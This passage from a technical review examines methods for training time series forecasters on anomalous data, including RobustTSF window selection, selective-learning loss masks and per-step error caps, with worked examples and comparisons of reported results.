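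A(x) = Σₖ w(k) · |xₖ − sₖ|,

where the weight w(k) is largest near the end. One version uses w(k) = exp(−(k − L)²), which is 1 for the last reading, 0.37 for the one before it and 0.02 for the one before that. The version that worked slightly better gives a single reading a weight of 1 and ignores all others. As printed, the formula picks out the last reading if positions count from 0 and the second to last if they count from 1. The paper's repair rule for faulty test inputs checks the last reading, which suggests counting from 0.

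Finally, the network trains with MAE on the windows that score below a threshold τ, also 0.3, and skips the rest:

loss = Σ |f(x) − y| over all pairs with A(x) < 0.3.

Suppose the true values rise by 0.1 an hour, and a constant anomaly adds 0.5 to the last of five inputs.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Target | Next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
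| Trend | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | | |

A straight trend misses the false reading by 0.5, for a penalty of 0.5. A trend that passed through it would bend by 0.5, −1.0 and 0.5 at three consecutive points, for a penalty of 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. The straight trend has the smaller penalty, so the deviation at x₅ is 0.5. The score is 0.5 with either weighting, and the window is left out of training. If the false reading were at x₄ instead, the score would be 0 with the single weight and 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.18 with the exponential one, and the window would be kept.

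The rule removes only part of the contamination. With 16 inputs and an anomaly rate of 30 percent, a window whose last reading is clean still has an average of 4.5 false readings among the other 15. The position experiment justifies accepting these false readings.

### Why the score leaves out the target

The score uses only the inputs, although false targets also harm training, because dropping pairs with unusual targets would change which futures the network is trained on. Suppose the values that follow a certain window are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a filter discards every pair with a target above 8. The median of the remaining targets is 4 instead of 5, so a network trained on them with MAE will forecast too low. If selection depends only on the inputs, the kept windows have the same futures as before and the same share η of false targets, which is the case the MAE theorems cover.

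The published procedure meets this condition only roughly, because it fits the trend to the whole series before cutting it into windows. In the example, suppose the target is also false and reads 1.1. A straight trend misses two readings by 0.5 each, which gives an objective of 1.0. A trend through both false readings bends by 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which gives a lower objective of 0.6. The trend therefore follows the false readings, the score falls to 0, and the window stays in the training set with a false last input and a false target.

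The rule treats real jumps in the data the same way. It drops a window that ends in a jump if the series falls back at the next step, and keeps it if the new level lasts. From the kept windows, the network can learn that jumps persist more often than they do. Fitting the trend only up to the last input would remove this dependence on the target. But the trend needs only one bend to follow a spike at the end of a series, so it would ignore the spike only if λ exceeded 1.

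The same arithmetic applies to long faults. If the trend follows a run of m equal false readings, it adds a penalty of 4λ times their offset, whatever the value of m, while not following the run adds m times the offset. With λ = 0.3, the trend therefore follows runs of two or more false readings but not a single one.

The results on runs of Gaussian anomalies fit this calculation. When a false reading has a 10 percent chance of continuing, RobustTSF lowers the error on Electricity from 0.201 for plain MAE training to 0.179. At 90 percent, it lowers the error only from 0.206 to 0.198, and online repair reaches 0.200. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to training on windows that are clean near the target, but the filter should miss most long runs at their setting of λ.

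### The comparison with other methods

In the main comparison, the small LSTM predicts one step ahead from 16 inputs. The training data has faults in both inputs and targets, while the test data is clean. The table gives the test MAE at an anomaly rate of 30 percent, first for the best of 30 epochs and then for the last.

| Method | Electricity, constant | Electricity, missing | Electricity, Gaussian | Traffic, constant | Traffic, missing | Traffic, Gaussian |
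|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE training only | 0.206 / 0.245 | 0.225 / 0.245 | 0.210 / 0.219 | 0.231 / 0.245 | 0.295 / 0.307 | 0.233 / 0.234 |
| Detect, replace, retrain | 0.214 / 0.232 | 0.212 / 0.237 | 0.193 / 0.207 | 0.222 / 0.230 | 0.280 / 0.281 | 0.218 / 0.223 |
| Online repair | 0.225 / 0.250 | 0.227 / 0.234 | 0.209 / 0.215 | 0.239 / 0.248 | 0.233 / 0.285 | 0.244 / 0.256 |
| Small-loss selection | 0.209 / 0.217 | 0.214 / 0.217 | 0.204 / 0.210 | 0.257 / 0.260 | 0.325 / 0.329 | 0.260 / 0.260 |
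| RobustTSF | 0.183 / 0.190 | 0.194 / 0.204 | 0.177 / 0.177 | 0.203 / 0.209 | 0.243 / 0.250 | 0.202 / 0.205 |

RobustTSF has the lowest last-epoch error across all 14 combinations of data and anomaly, including the clean ones and those at 10 percent. It also has the lowest best-epoch error in all but one, Traffic with 30 percent missing values, where online repair does better. None of the other three methods beats plain MAE training in every column. On a laptop, one training run took 37 seconds with RobustTSF, compared with 27 for plain training, 68 for detect-and-retrain and 89 for online repair.

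Three repeat runs on Electricity gave nearly the same averages, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.002 for RobustTSF and 0.004 to 0.006 for plain MAE training at the 30 percent rate. The gaps between the two methods, 0.025 to 0.033, are much larger than these deviations.

The ablations on Electricity, again at 30 percent, separate the two parts of the method:

| Variant | Constant | Missing | Gaussian |
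|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, no selection | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Selection, MSE in place of MAE | 0.193 | 0.249 | 0.181 |
| Random selection, MAE | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.201 |
| Selection based on a forecaster's errors, MAE | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| RobustTSF | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.177 |

For Gaussian anomalies, selection accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the choice of loss hardly matters. Missing anomalies need both selection and a robust loss, because selection leaves the false zeros in the targets and training with MSE moves the forecasts towards them. For constant offsets, selecting windows by a forecaster's errors gives worse results than no selection.

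Random selection, which drops the same share of windows at random, performs worse than RobustTSF throughout. It still beats training on all windows for two of the three anomaly types. Dropping data at random should not help, so single runs in these tables can probably differ by about 0.01 by chance.

RobustTSF also lowers the MAE without added faults, from 0.182 to 0.177 on Electricity and from 0.194 to 0.185 on Traffic. Cheng and colleagues attribute this improvement to faults already in the recordings. They do not report which windows the rule drops from these datasets, so some of the dropped windows could contain genuine one-hour peaks.

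The small LSTM is a weak baseline. On Electricity, DLinear without any filter does about as well as RobustTSF with constant anomalies (an error of 0.189 against 0.183) and missing-value anomalies (0.198 against 0.194). With Gaussian anomalies, its error rises to 0.347, against 0.177 for RobustTSF, and on Traffic it is worse than RobustTSF for every anomaly type. Choosing a simple backbone can therefore improve robustness as much as selecting training windows, but only for some anomaly types.

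### Choosing a model without clean data

Cheng and colleagues take their best-epoch scores from the clean test set because, they argue, the validation data selects models badly. In practice, that data comes from the same contaminated record as the training data.

When validation targets contain constant anomalies, choosing a model by validation MAE can favor the bias that robust training is meant to avoid. Suppose a forecaster's errors on clean data are normal with a standard deviation of 0.26, about right for one-step forecasts on Electricity, and 30 percent of validation targets are 0.5 too high. The forecaster with the lowest validation MAE is then about 0.12 too high everywhere.

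Cheng and colleagues tested contaminated validation data by running plain MAE training in six settings on Electricity. The epoch with the best validation score had a test MAE 0.018 higher, on average, than the best epoch. In the main comparison, the last epoch's test MAE was 0.019 higher than the best epoch's, so choosing an epoch with contaminated validation data worked about as well as using no validation data.

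The last-epoch figures are the fairer comparison because they require no clean data, and they show an even clearer advantage for RobustTSF. On Electricity with constant anomalies, its lead over plain MAE training grows from 0.023 to 0.055. Cheng and colleagues fix the thresholds λ and τ at 0.3 throughout and report that performance changes little around those values, but that evidence comes from the same datasets.

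The harm depends on the type of fault. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic series, scores twelve forecasting models against both the noisy observations and the underlying clean signal. With independent zero-mean noise of variance σ², each model's expected MSE against the observations is its MSE against the clean signal plus σ². The better model therefore still has the lower expected MSE, although strong noise can hide small differences in a short validation period. Constant and missing anomalies do not average out to zero, so they can reverse the ranking in a validation period of any length.

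### Longer horizons, other networks and real faults

The benefit shrinks as the horizon grows. For one-step forecasts on Electricity with 30 percent anomalies, RobustTSF reduces the error of plain MAE training by 11 to 16 percent, depending on the anomaly type. With 12 inputs and a horizon of 12, the reduction is 4 to 7 percent. With 96 inputs, a horizon of 8 and an anomaly rate of 20 percent, it is 3 to 6 percent. All of these horizons are much shorter than the 96 to 720 steps of the standard benchmarks. A longer horizon also puts more false values into each target, and selection does not remove them.

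On other backbones the gains are often larger. The table shows the best-epoch MAE on Electricity at 30 percent, without and with RobustTSF.

| Backbone | Constant | Missing | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.304 → 0.277 | 0.385 → 0.287 | 0.302 → 0.286 |
| TCN | 0.218 → 0.192 | 0.232 → 0.206 | 0.211 → 0.186 |
| Autoformer | 0.281 → 0.252 | 0.341 → 0.289 | 0.396 → 0.316 |
| Informer | 0.190 → 0.172 | 0.344 → 0.186 | 0.231 → 0.186 |
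| FEDformer | 0.203 → 0.179 | 0.271 → 0.195 | 0.312 → 0.190 |

The Transformer and TCN baselines already train with MAE, so the first two rows show the effect of selection alone. The last three backbones, all Transformer variants, follow FEDformer's official settings, which use squared error, so some of their improvement, perhaps most of it for missing values, may come from the change of loss.

To test natural faults, Cheng and colleagues use server measurements from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which contain real incidents. In the three sets of results they report for these measurements and the M4 collection of monthly series, RobustTSF's error is 1, 5 and 24 percent lower than that of the next best method. However, they list both collections as having anomalies added by hand, so the test may also have included artificial faults.

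### Results from another group

*Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025) compares RobustTSF with its own method, Co-TSFA. Co-TSFA adds artificial surges to the training data and trains the network to change its internal representation only when a surge also changes future values. It uses TimesNet, a much larger convolutional network. The table gives the MAE on clean Traffic test data after training on data with 30 percent anomalies.

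| Anomaly in training | RobustTSF, Cheng and colleagues | RobustTSF, Ekstrand and colleagues | Co-TSFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.185 | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| constant | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.181 |
| missing | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.298 |
| Gaussian | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.354 |

The two sets of RobustTSF figures agree closely. Ekstrand and colleagues describe stopping early on validation loss, so choosing epochs on the test set probably contributed little to the original scores. Co-TSFA is clearly more accurate than RobustTSF on clean data, but less accurate with missing and Gaussian anomalies in training. Co-TSFA trains with MSE and was designed for faults at test time, so this result supports RobustTSF for contaminated training data, the situation it was built for.

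Ekstrand and colleagues also tested lasting disturbances by adding surges that continue into the forecast horizon to both the training and test data. On Electricity, the MAE was 2.78 for RobustTSF and 0.39 for Co-TSFA, which had learned from surges of the same shape. After the same training, their MAEs on clean test data were almost equal, at 0.218 and 0.215. The training surges had barely harmed what RobustTSF learned about normal conditions, but it could not predict how a surge would continue.

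Dropping windows also leaves less data for training. With 30 percent Gaussian anomalies and only 1 percent of the Electricity training data, about 180 hours, RobustTSF did slightly worse than plain MAE training (0.913 against 0.901). With 10 percent of the data, it did much better (0.418 against 0.578).

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include RobustTSF co-author Qingsong Wen, argue in *DropoutTS* that methods which prune data fail to balance effectiveness and efficiency. Their method keeps every window and estimates how noisy each one is from how poorly a few frequencies reproduce it. During training, it randomly switches off a larger share of the network's units for noisier windows, which makes the noise harder to memorise. They report consistent gains across backbones.

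## Masking unreliable time steps in the loss

A deep forecaster can overfit a series even without added faults. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting*, trained iTransformer on ETTh1 with a horizon of 336 steps, and its test error started to rise after the third epoch. They attribute this to noisy or anomalous target steps. A network with enough weights can memorise these steps, but their details do not recur in later data.

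Their remedy, selective learning, keeps every training window and leaves some of the target steps out of the loss. (RobustTSF, by contrast, drops whole windows and judges them by their inputs.) With mₕ = 1 for a step that stays in and mₕ = 0 for one that drops out, the loss is

loss = Σₕ mₕ · (yₕ − ŷₕ)² / Σₕ mₕ.

Each series has its own mask, which changes during training. With masking, the test error in the iTransformer example levels off instead of rising and ends 8.1 percent lower. Two rules decide which time steps to drop.

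### Steps on which the forecasts disagree

Because training windows overlap, the network predicts most time steps H times per epoch, once at each position in the horizon. For the uncertainty mask, the program stores the residual (recorded value minus forecast) from each prediction and estimates the entropy of each step's residuals, a measure of their spread. If the residuals are normal with variance σ², the entropy is ½ ln(2πe σ²), so ranking steps by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by variance. Once per epoch, the program ranks all steps of the training series and drops the r_u percent with the highest entropy from the loss. The first epoch runs without this mask.

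The recorded value is the same in all H residuals of a step, so it cancels out of their variance. The mask therefore measures how much the forecasts from different windows disagree, whether or not the recorded value is correct. If 96 forecasts all lie close to 1 and the recorded value is a false 6, every residual is close to 5, so the variance is small and the false target stays in the loss.

A real change in the series can produce a large variance among forecasts of the same time step. Suppose a building's hourly load rises permanently from 100 to 160 kilowatts, and the forecasts follow the latest level in the window. With H = 96, half of the forecasts for the step 48 hours after the change come from windows that end before the change and are near 100, while the other half come from windows that include the new level and are near 160. Their standard deviation is about 30 kilowatts. If forecasts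 for ordinary steps vary by only a few kilowatts, the mask will drop this step, although its recorded value is correct.

The stored residuals also come from different points in training, when the network had different weights. Fu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the variance is at most proportional to the learning rate and to the number of updates per epoch. The bound contains constants that are unknown for real networks, so in practice it serves only as a reason to use small learning rates and large batches.

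### Steps that a simple model also misses

Dropping the steps with the largest errors would catch many false targets, but early in training the errors are also large on patterns that the network has yet to learn. The anomaly mask tries to separate the two cases with a second, simpler forecaster. Fu and colleagues first train DLinear on the same training data until it converges, and treat its error at each step as an estimate of the lowest error attainable there. With f for the main network's forecast and g for DLinear's, each target step y gets the score

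S = |y − f| − |y − g|.

The program drops the r_a percent of steps with the lowest scores in each target window. Here is an invented window of four steps, early in training:

| Target step | Recorded y | Main network f | DLinear g | Main error | DLinear error | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary hour, learned | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| evening rise, partly learned | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
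| daily peak, not yet learned | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| false spike | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 |

A filter that drops the half of the time steps with the largest errors would remove the false spike and the daily peak, so the network would never learn the peak. Dropping the half with the lowest S instead removes the false spike and the ordinary hour, where the network has little left to learn. The daily peak then accounts for 94 percent of the remaining squared error.

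Fu and colleagues do not discuss how the score behaves when y lies above or below both forecasts. If y is above both, S equals g − f, whatever the size of y, so a spike of 600 would score the same −0.2 as a spike of 6. If y is below both, S equals f − g. The lowest scores therefore go to targets that would pull the main forecast further from DLinear's, and the highest to targets that would pull it closer. If the main network had forecast 0.5 for the spike, S would have been +0.5 and the spike would have stayed in the loss, with a large gradient. Once the forecast rises past DLinear's 1.0, the score turns negative and the spike becomes a candidate for masking. The mask thus limits how far a network can memorise a false value, provided DLinear has not learned the fault too.

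### How the masks combine

Both masks use a 1 to mark the steps to keep, and the paper combines them with a logical OR. Read literally, this drops a step from the loss only if both masks drop it. If each mask independently drops 30 percent of the steps, the combined mask would drop 9 percent, compared with 51 percent if one mask were enough to drop a step.

The pseudocode in the appendix repeats the OR, but the experiments don't fit it. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues vary the ratio of one mask and set the other's to zero. A mask with a ratio of zero keeps every step, so under a literal OR no step would be dropped and the ratio could not affect the results. It does affect them, so the program almost certainly drops a step if either mask excludes it.

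### Results on eight datasets

Fu and colleagues trained six backbones with and without the masks: Informer, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimesNet, Crossformer (a Transformer that also relates the series to one another) and TimeMixer (a multilayer perceptron that works at several time scales). The eight datasets include ILI, which has 966 weeks of US data on influenza-like illness and is forecast 24 to 60 weeks ahead. The table gives the default masking ratios and the test MSE, averaged over four horizons, for the backbone that improves most with the masks and for a stronger one.

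| Test set | Uncertainty ratio | Anomaly ratio | Informer, without → with masks | iTransformer, without → with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 30% | 30% | 1.289 → 0.538 | 0.458 → 0.415 |
| ETTh2 | 10% | 60% | 3.007 → 1.718 | 0.401 → 0.382 |
| ETTm1 | 20% | 20% | 0.717 → 0.363 | 0.371 → 0.357 |
| ETTm2 | 20% | 50% | 1.485 → 0.494 | 0.273 → 0.256 |
| Electricity | 10% | 10% | 0.342 → 0.292 | 0.164 → 0.157 |
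| Exchange | none | 90% | 1.520 → 0.814 | 0.364 → 0.343 |
| Weather | 10% | 20% | 0.337 → 0.273 | 0.235 → 0.229 |
| ILI | 10% | 10% | 4.953 → 3.997 | 1.909 → 1.710 |

They report an improvement in all 192 combinations of backbone, dataset and horizon, although four of the MSE pairs are identical to three decimal places. On average, the MSE falls by 37.4 percent for Informer, 15.6 percent for Crossformer, 8.4 percent for TimesNet, 6.5 percent for iTransformer and 4.3 percent for TimeMixer. The Informer and iTransformer averages cover six of the eight datasets; over all eight, they are about 39.6 and 5.9 percent.

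Masking helps PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer even though they already use RevIN, which rescales each window, but the gains are smallest on these three. Informer with masks still has a higher MSE than plain PatchTST on every dataset, so anyone still using Informer would gain more from switching to a better backbone than from adding masks.

The masks also help when a network is tested on a dataset it was not trained on. Fu and colleagues trained three backbones on one ETT dataset and tested them on another, in six pairings, and masking lowered the error in all 18 cases. The largest reductions came in the hardest transfers. From ETTm2 to ETTm1, for example, masking cut TimesNet's MSE from 0.727 to 0.459. An iTransformer trained with masks on ETTh1 reached an MSE of 0.394 on ETTh2, slightly better than the 0.401 of an iTransformer trained without masks on ETTh2 itself.

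Selective learning moderately increases training time and memory use. On ETTh1, an epoch of iTransformer takes 2.4 seconds instead of 2.0. For Electricity with a horizon of 336, the stored residuals take up about 7 gigabytes of memory. Each horizon also needs its own DLinear model. BasicTS, an open-source forecasting library, has included selective learning since October 2025.

### Which parts of the method matter

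Training on fewer target steps might help by itself, as a form of regularisation. To test this, Fu and colleagues replaced the two masks with random ones that drop the same share of steps. The table shows the MSE of iTransformer.

| Variant | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Electricity | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.458 | 0.273 | 0.164 | 0.235 |
| Random masks | 0.457 | 0.274 | 0.165 | 0.237 |
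| Anomaly mask only | 0.436 | 0.265 | 0.162 | 0.232 |
| Uncertainty mask only | 0.431 | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.234 |
| Both masks | 0.415 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.229 |

Masking random steps does not improve the forecasts, so the choice of steps matters. The evidence for this is clearer than in the equivalent test of RobustTSF, where random selection sometimes helped. Each mask alone gives roughly half of the full gain on ETTh1 and ETTm2.

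Updating the anomaly mask during training also lowers the MSE. With a fixed mask, the MSE is 0.426 on ETTh1, 0.264 on ETTm2 and 0.358 on Exchange, compared with 0.415, 0.256 and 0.343 with an updated mask. The fixed mask still achieves about three quarters of the updated mask's improvement on ETTh1, but less than a third on Exchange.

The uncertainty mask can seriously harm forecasts on clean data. Fu and colleagues built a noise-free series from a linear trend and daily, weekly and yearly waves. Dropping the most uncertain 10 percent of steps raised iTransformer's MSE from 0.030 to 0.157, but its MAE only from 0.084 to 0.085. This difference suggests a few very bad forecasts, probably at the kind of steps the network no longer trained on. The anomaly mask kept the MSE between 0.029 and 0.030 at every masking ratio they tried. They recommend caution when using the uncertainty mask on clean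 data.

### Other losses and an independent re-test

Fu and colleagues also compare selective learning with three losses that change how a forecast is scored against the whole target window. TILDE-Q scores a forecast on how well it matches the target's shape and tolerates some distortions of that shape. FreDF adds an error computed on the frequencies of the forecast and target, because neighbouring target values are correlated. PS loss compares the statistics of the forecast and target patch by patch. All results are test MSE for iTransformer.

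| Test set | Plain MSE | TILDE-Q | FreDF | PS loss | Selective learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.458 | 0.432 | 0.450 | 0.427 | 0.415 |
| ETTm2 | 0.273 | 0.263 | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.257 |
| Exchange | 0.364 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.366 | 0.343 |
| Weather | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.229 |

On the Exchange dataset, all three alternatives do worse than plain MSE training. Matching the shape or spectrum of a target helps little if most of that shape is unpredictable.

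Park, Kang and Kang (2026), in *Not All Variables Agree*, repeated the comparison with a look-back window of 96, a single random seed and the default masking ratios, and got a less uniform result. Selective learning had a lower test MSE than plain training in 15 of 20 cases, tied in one and was worse in four. Averages over the four horizons show where the two experiments differ:

| Test set | Fu and colleagues, without → with masks | Park and colleagues, without → with masks |
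|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.458 → 0.415 | 0.551 → 0.554 |
| ETTh2 | 0.401 → 0.382 | 0.339 → 0.325 |
| ETTm1 | 0.371 → 0.357 | 0.506 → 0.493 |
| ETTm2 | 0.273 → 0.256 | 0.234 → 0.227 |
| Exchange | 0.364 → 0.343 | 0.457 → 0.485 |

The gains on ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2 remain, at 3 to 4 percent. The large gain on ETTh1 disappears, and results on Exchange get worse because of the longest horizon, where the MSE rises from 1.099 to 1.228. Park and colleagues had little reason to tune selective learning, because they propose a rival method that adjusts the gradients of the separate series. Still, a user who relies on the default settings will probably get results closer to theirs.

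Neither experiment includes training with MAE or RobustTSF, and neither adds faults to the data. Nobody has yet shown how well selective learning works on the constant, missing and Gaussian anomalies of Cheng and colleagues. The only hint of how it compares with MAE training comes from ETTh2. Switching iTransformer from MSE to MAE training lowered the test MSE by 1 percent or less in *RI-Loss*, while selective learning lowered it by 4 to 5 percent in both experiments above. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that masking does more than limit the influence of large errors.

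### Tuning the ratios

The claim of 192 improvements out of 192 also depends on how Fu and colleagues tuned the models. They kept each backbone's original settings and tuned only the two masking ratios. With both ratios at zero, selective learning is the same as ordinary training, so searching over the ratios can hardly give a much worse result than the baseline and offers several chances to beat it. For a new dataset, they advise tuning the uncertainty ratio first, then the anomaly ratio, and finally searching around the resulting pair. An operator whose validation data contains faults would have to tune the ratios using unreliable scores.

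For Exchange, the best setting drops 90 percent of the target steps in each window. Fu and colleagues explain that market events which do not generalise outweigh ordinary noise in this dataset, but anomalies can hardly make up 90 percent of the steps. More likely, the mask acts as a strong regulariser here, because daily exchange rates offer little to learn and the mask favours targets that keep a large network close to a linear model. Consistent with this, simpler estimation models worked better on Exchange and ETTh1, while more complex ones worked better on the strongly periodic Weather data, although the choice of estimation model made little difference overall.

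### Rare events

Both masks may exclude time steps during a storm or a sudden surge in demand as anomalies. According to Fu and colleagues, the network first learns the steps that generalise best, and because the masks change during training, steps excluded early on can return to the loss later. They concede that forecasts of extreme events may still suffer, and they recommend updating the network further after deployment where such events are critical.

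The reply is only partly convincing. A real peak that neither forecaster predicted gets the same score as a false spike, because the size of the value cancels out. The peak returns to the loss when the main forecast falls below DLinear's at that step, which doesn't indicate whether the peak was real. The experiments don't settle the question because they don't score extreme events separately.

Zhong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on selective learning, make the same objection to any method that either keeps or drops data. They tested their own method, DropoutTS, together with the masks. On ILI, selective learning alone lowered the MSE from 8.038 to 6.461, and adding DropoutTS lowered it further to 6.336.

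### Reducing weights instead of dropping steps

A softer alternative is to give doubtful data less weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Predictability-aware Training Framework for Time Series Forecasting and Classification*, do this for whole training windows. They sort each batch into groups by loss and give higher-loss groups less weight. A high loss becomes a less reliable sign of noise as training goes on, so later stages add coarser groupings that reduce the weight of more windows. To avoid abrupt changes, they average the loss over old and new groupings. They also train two networks side by side, each using the other's ranking, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. On long-horizon forecasting, average error reductions range from 2 to 9.79 percent.

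*Not All Data are Good Labels* (2025) replaces some suspect parts of a target with values from a reconstruction of the series, which gives the network something to learn at those steps.

Selective learning does not carry over directly to foundation models. It needs repeated residuals for each time step, which cannot be gathered when training windows are sampled from huge collections. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) selects whole windows instead. It scores every window with an already trained foundation model, then discards the lowest- and highest-scoring windows within each data source.

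## Limiting the error at each forecast step

Masking leaves out time steps that a network struggles to predict. In *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024) instead cap the average error at each position in the horizon and give more weight during training to any position that exceeds its cap.

Hounie and colleagues want to prevent large errors at particular steps, which a good average can hide. Suppose one forecaster has expected squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 over a three-hour horizon, and another has 0.4 at every hour. Both average 0.4, so ordinary training does not favor either, but someone who must schedule a power plant three hours ahead would want the second. Hounie and colleagues measure how much the error varies between steps by its standard deviation across the horizon, here called the error spread, which is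 0.22 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

Errors usually grow the further ahead a model forecasts, but not always smoothly. Some of the trained Transformers had flat error curves, and others had peaks in the middle. For one model on the Exchange dataset, the error fell towards the end of the horizon.

### How the caps change the training weights

With ℓₕ for the expected loss at step h and εₕ for its cap, the problem is to

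minimise (1/H) · Σₕ ℓₕ, subject to ℓₕ ≤ εₕ for every step h.

Each cap applies to an average over all windows, so a single forecast can still miss by any amount. To enforce the caps, the algorithm gives each step a multiplier λₕ, which is never negative, and works with the combined objective

Σₕ (1/H + λₕ) · ℓₕ − Σₕ λₕ · εₕ.

For each batch of training windows, it first adjusts the network to reduce this objective, in which step h has the weight 1/H + λₕ. It then updates every multiplier with a step size r, the dual rate:

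λₕ ← max(0, λₕ + r · (ℓₕ − εₕ)).

Here is one update for the first forecaster, with a cap of 0.5 at every step, a dual rate of 0.1 and multipliers that start at 0:

| Step | Loss | Loss minus cap | New multiplier | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.353 |

If the third loss stayed at 0.7, ten updates would raise its weight to 0.533. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the multiplier shrinks again. In the experiments, the dual rate is 0.01 and all multipliers start at 1, so the forecast steps start with equal weights that diverge slowly.

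Giving a forecast step's loss more weight helps only if the steps share parameters. In a single linear layer trained with squared error, each step has its own parameters, so multiplying its loss by a positive number leaves their best values unchanged. Deep networks share most of their parameters across steps. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) found that, at a horizon of 720 on ETTh1 and Weather, the gradients from different parts of the horizon conflict in direction and differ in size. Reweighting the losses can change how much each step influences the shared parameters, but it cannot reduce a step's error below the level set by the part of the future that the input does not determine.

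### Relaxed caps and growing caps

If the model cannot meet a cap, the cap's multiplier keeps growing. Suppose the loss at the third step cannot go below 0.6. With a cap of 0.5 and a dual rate of 0.1, its multiplier rises by at least 0.01 at every update, and the other steps have less and less relative weight in training.

The resilient version lets the algorithm raise each cap by ζₕ, with a penalty that grows with the increase. Caps that can be met stay unchanged. If the penalty is ζₕ², the increase settles where the penalty's derivative, 2ζₕ, equals the multiplier. In the example, the cap rises by 0.1 to 0.6, the multiplier stops at 0.2 and the weight stops at 0.533.

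The error cap can also increase with each forecast step, following a straight line or an exponential curve fitted to the errors of an ordinary model. This suits data where later steps are harder to predict, because a constant cap tight enough to constrain the early steps may be impossible to meet at later ones.

### What the duality theory guarantees

The algorithm works on the dual of the constrained problem, which is to find the multipliers that maximize the smallest achievable value of the combined objective. If the constrained problem is convex and some solution stays strictly below every cap, the two problems have the same optimal value. For neural networks, the optimal value of the dual can be lower, and the difference is called the duality gap.

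*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) develops the theory that bounds this kind of gap. For fixed caps, Hounie and colleagues use the bound (1 + λ*) · M · ν plus a term for sampling error, where λ* is the size of the optimal multipliers, M is the steepest rate at which the loss can rise with the forecast error, and ν measures how closely the network can approximate any function in a larger, convex class. Tight caps lead to large multipliers, which weaken the guarantee. Hounie and colleagues list squared error among the losses the theory covers, but M is finite for squared error only if the errors are bounded. Even then, a badly wrong target value can make M very large.

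A small gap means that the two optimal *values* are close, but Hounie and colleagues point out that it does not in general guarantee that the network at the end of training meets the caps or has a nearly optimal average loss. They rely on later theory and practical experience for that. The sampling term accounts for the difference between the training data and the distribution that produced it, so the bound does not cover data from a changed process.

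### Results across 288 settings

Hounie and colleagues tested seven Transformers and one other architecture, FiLM, on nine datasets at four horizons, for a total of 288 settings. With constant caps, the error spread on test data fell by 3.47 percent on average and the test MSE by 4.47 percent.

These results use the best of six caps in each setting. The six caps are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of an ordinary model's errors, computed on the training data and on the validation data. The best cap is the one with the lowest validation MSE, so it is chosen for average accuracy rather than for even error across forecast steps. Training time also differs, because the capped models train for a full ten epochs while the ordinary ones can stop early.

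The average improvement in MSE comes mostly from a few older architectures. Averaged over the 36 settings for each architecture, the full results give these changes:

| Backbone | Average change in test MSE with constant caps |
|---|---|
| Reformer | −16% |
| Informer | −9% |
| Autoformer | −9% |
| Transformer | −3% |
| Pyraformer | −2% |
| FiLM | −1% |
| Nonstationary Transformer | 0% |
| iTransformer | +4% |

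Capping the error at each forecast step lowers the MSE in about 59 percent of settings and raises it in about 30 percent. Some of the biggest gains are in models that do very poorly without caps. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 720, caps cut Reformer's MSE from 2.062 to 0.711, but iTransformer gets 0.323 without them. Caps raise iTransformer's MSE by 5 to 9 percent on Electricity, 10 to 12 percent on Traffic and 9 to 34 percent on Exchange. FiLM does worst on Traffic, where caps raise its MSE by 35 to 59 percent and make its error spread 2.5 to 5 times as large.

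On Electricity, Hounie and colleagues also tried exponentially growing caps with three of the architectures. These are averages over the four horizons:

| Backbone | MSE: no caps | MSE: constant | MSE: exponential | Spread: no caps | Spread: constant | Spread: exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstationary Transformer | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Pyraformer | 0.301 | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
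| Reformer | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

For the first two, constant caps give the most even errors, and exponential caps give the lowest average error. Neither helps Reformer, whose errors on this dataset were already fairly even.

The spread can grow even when the average error falls. For Reformer on Weather at a horizon of 720, caps raised the spread by 371 percent, from 0.039 to 0.184, while the MSE fell from 0.963 to 0.788. The errors became less even because the capped model was much more accurate early in the horizon. A model can also reduce its spread by getting worse at the easy steps, so the spread means little without the average error.

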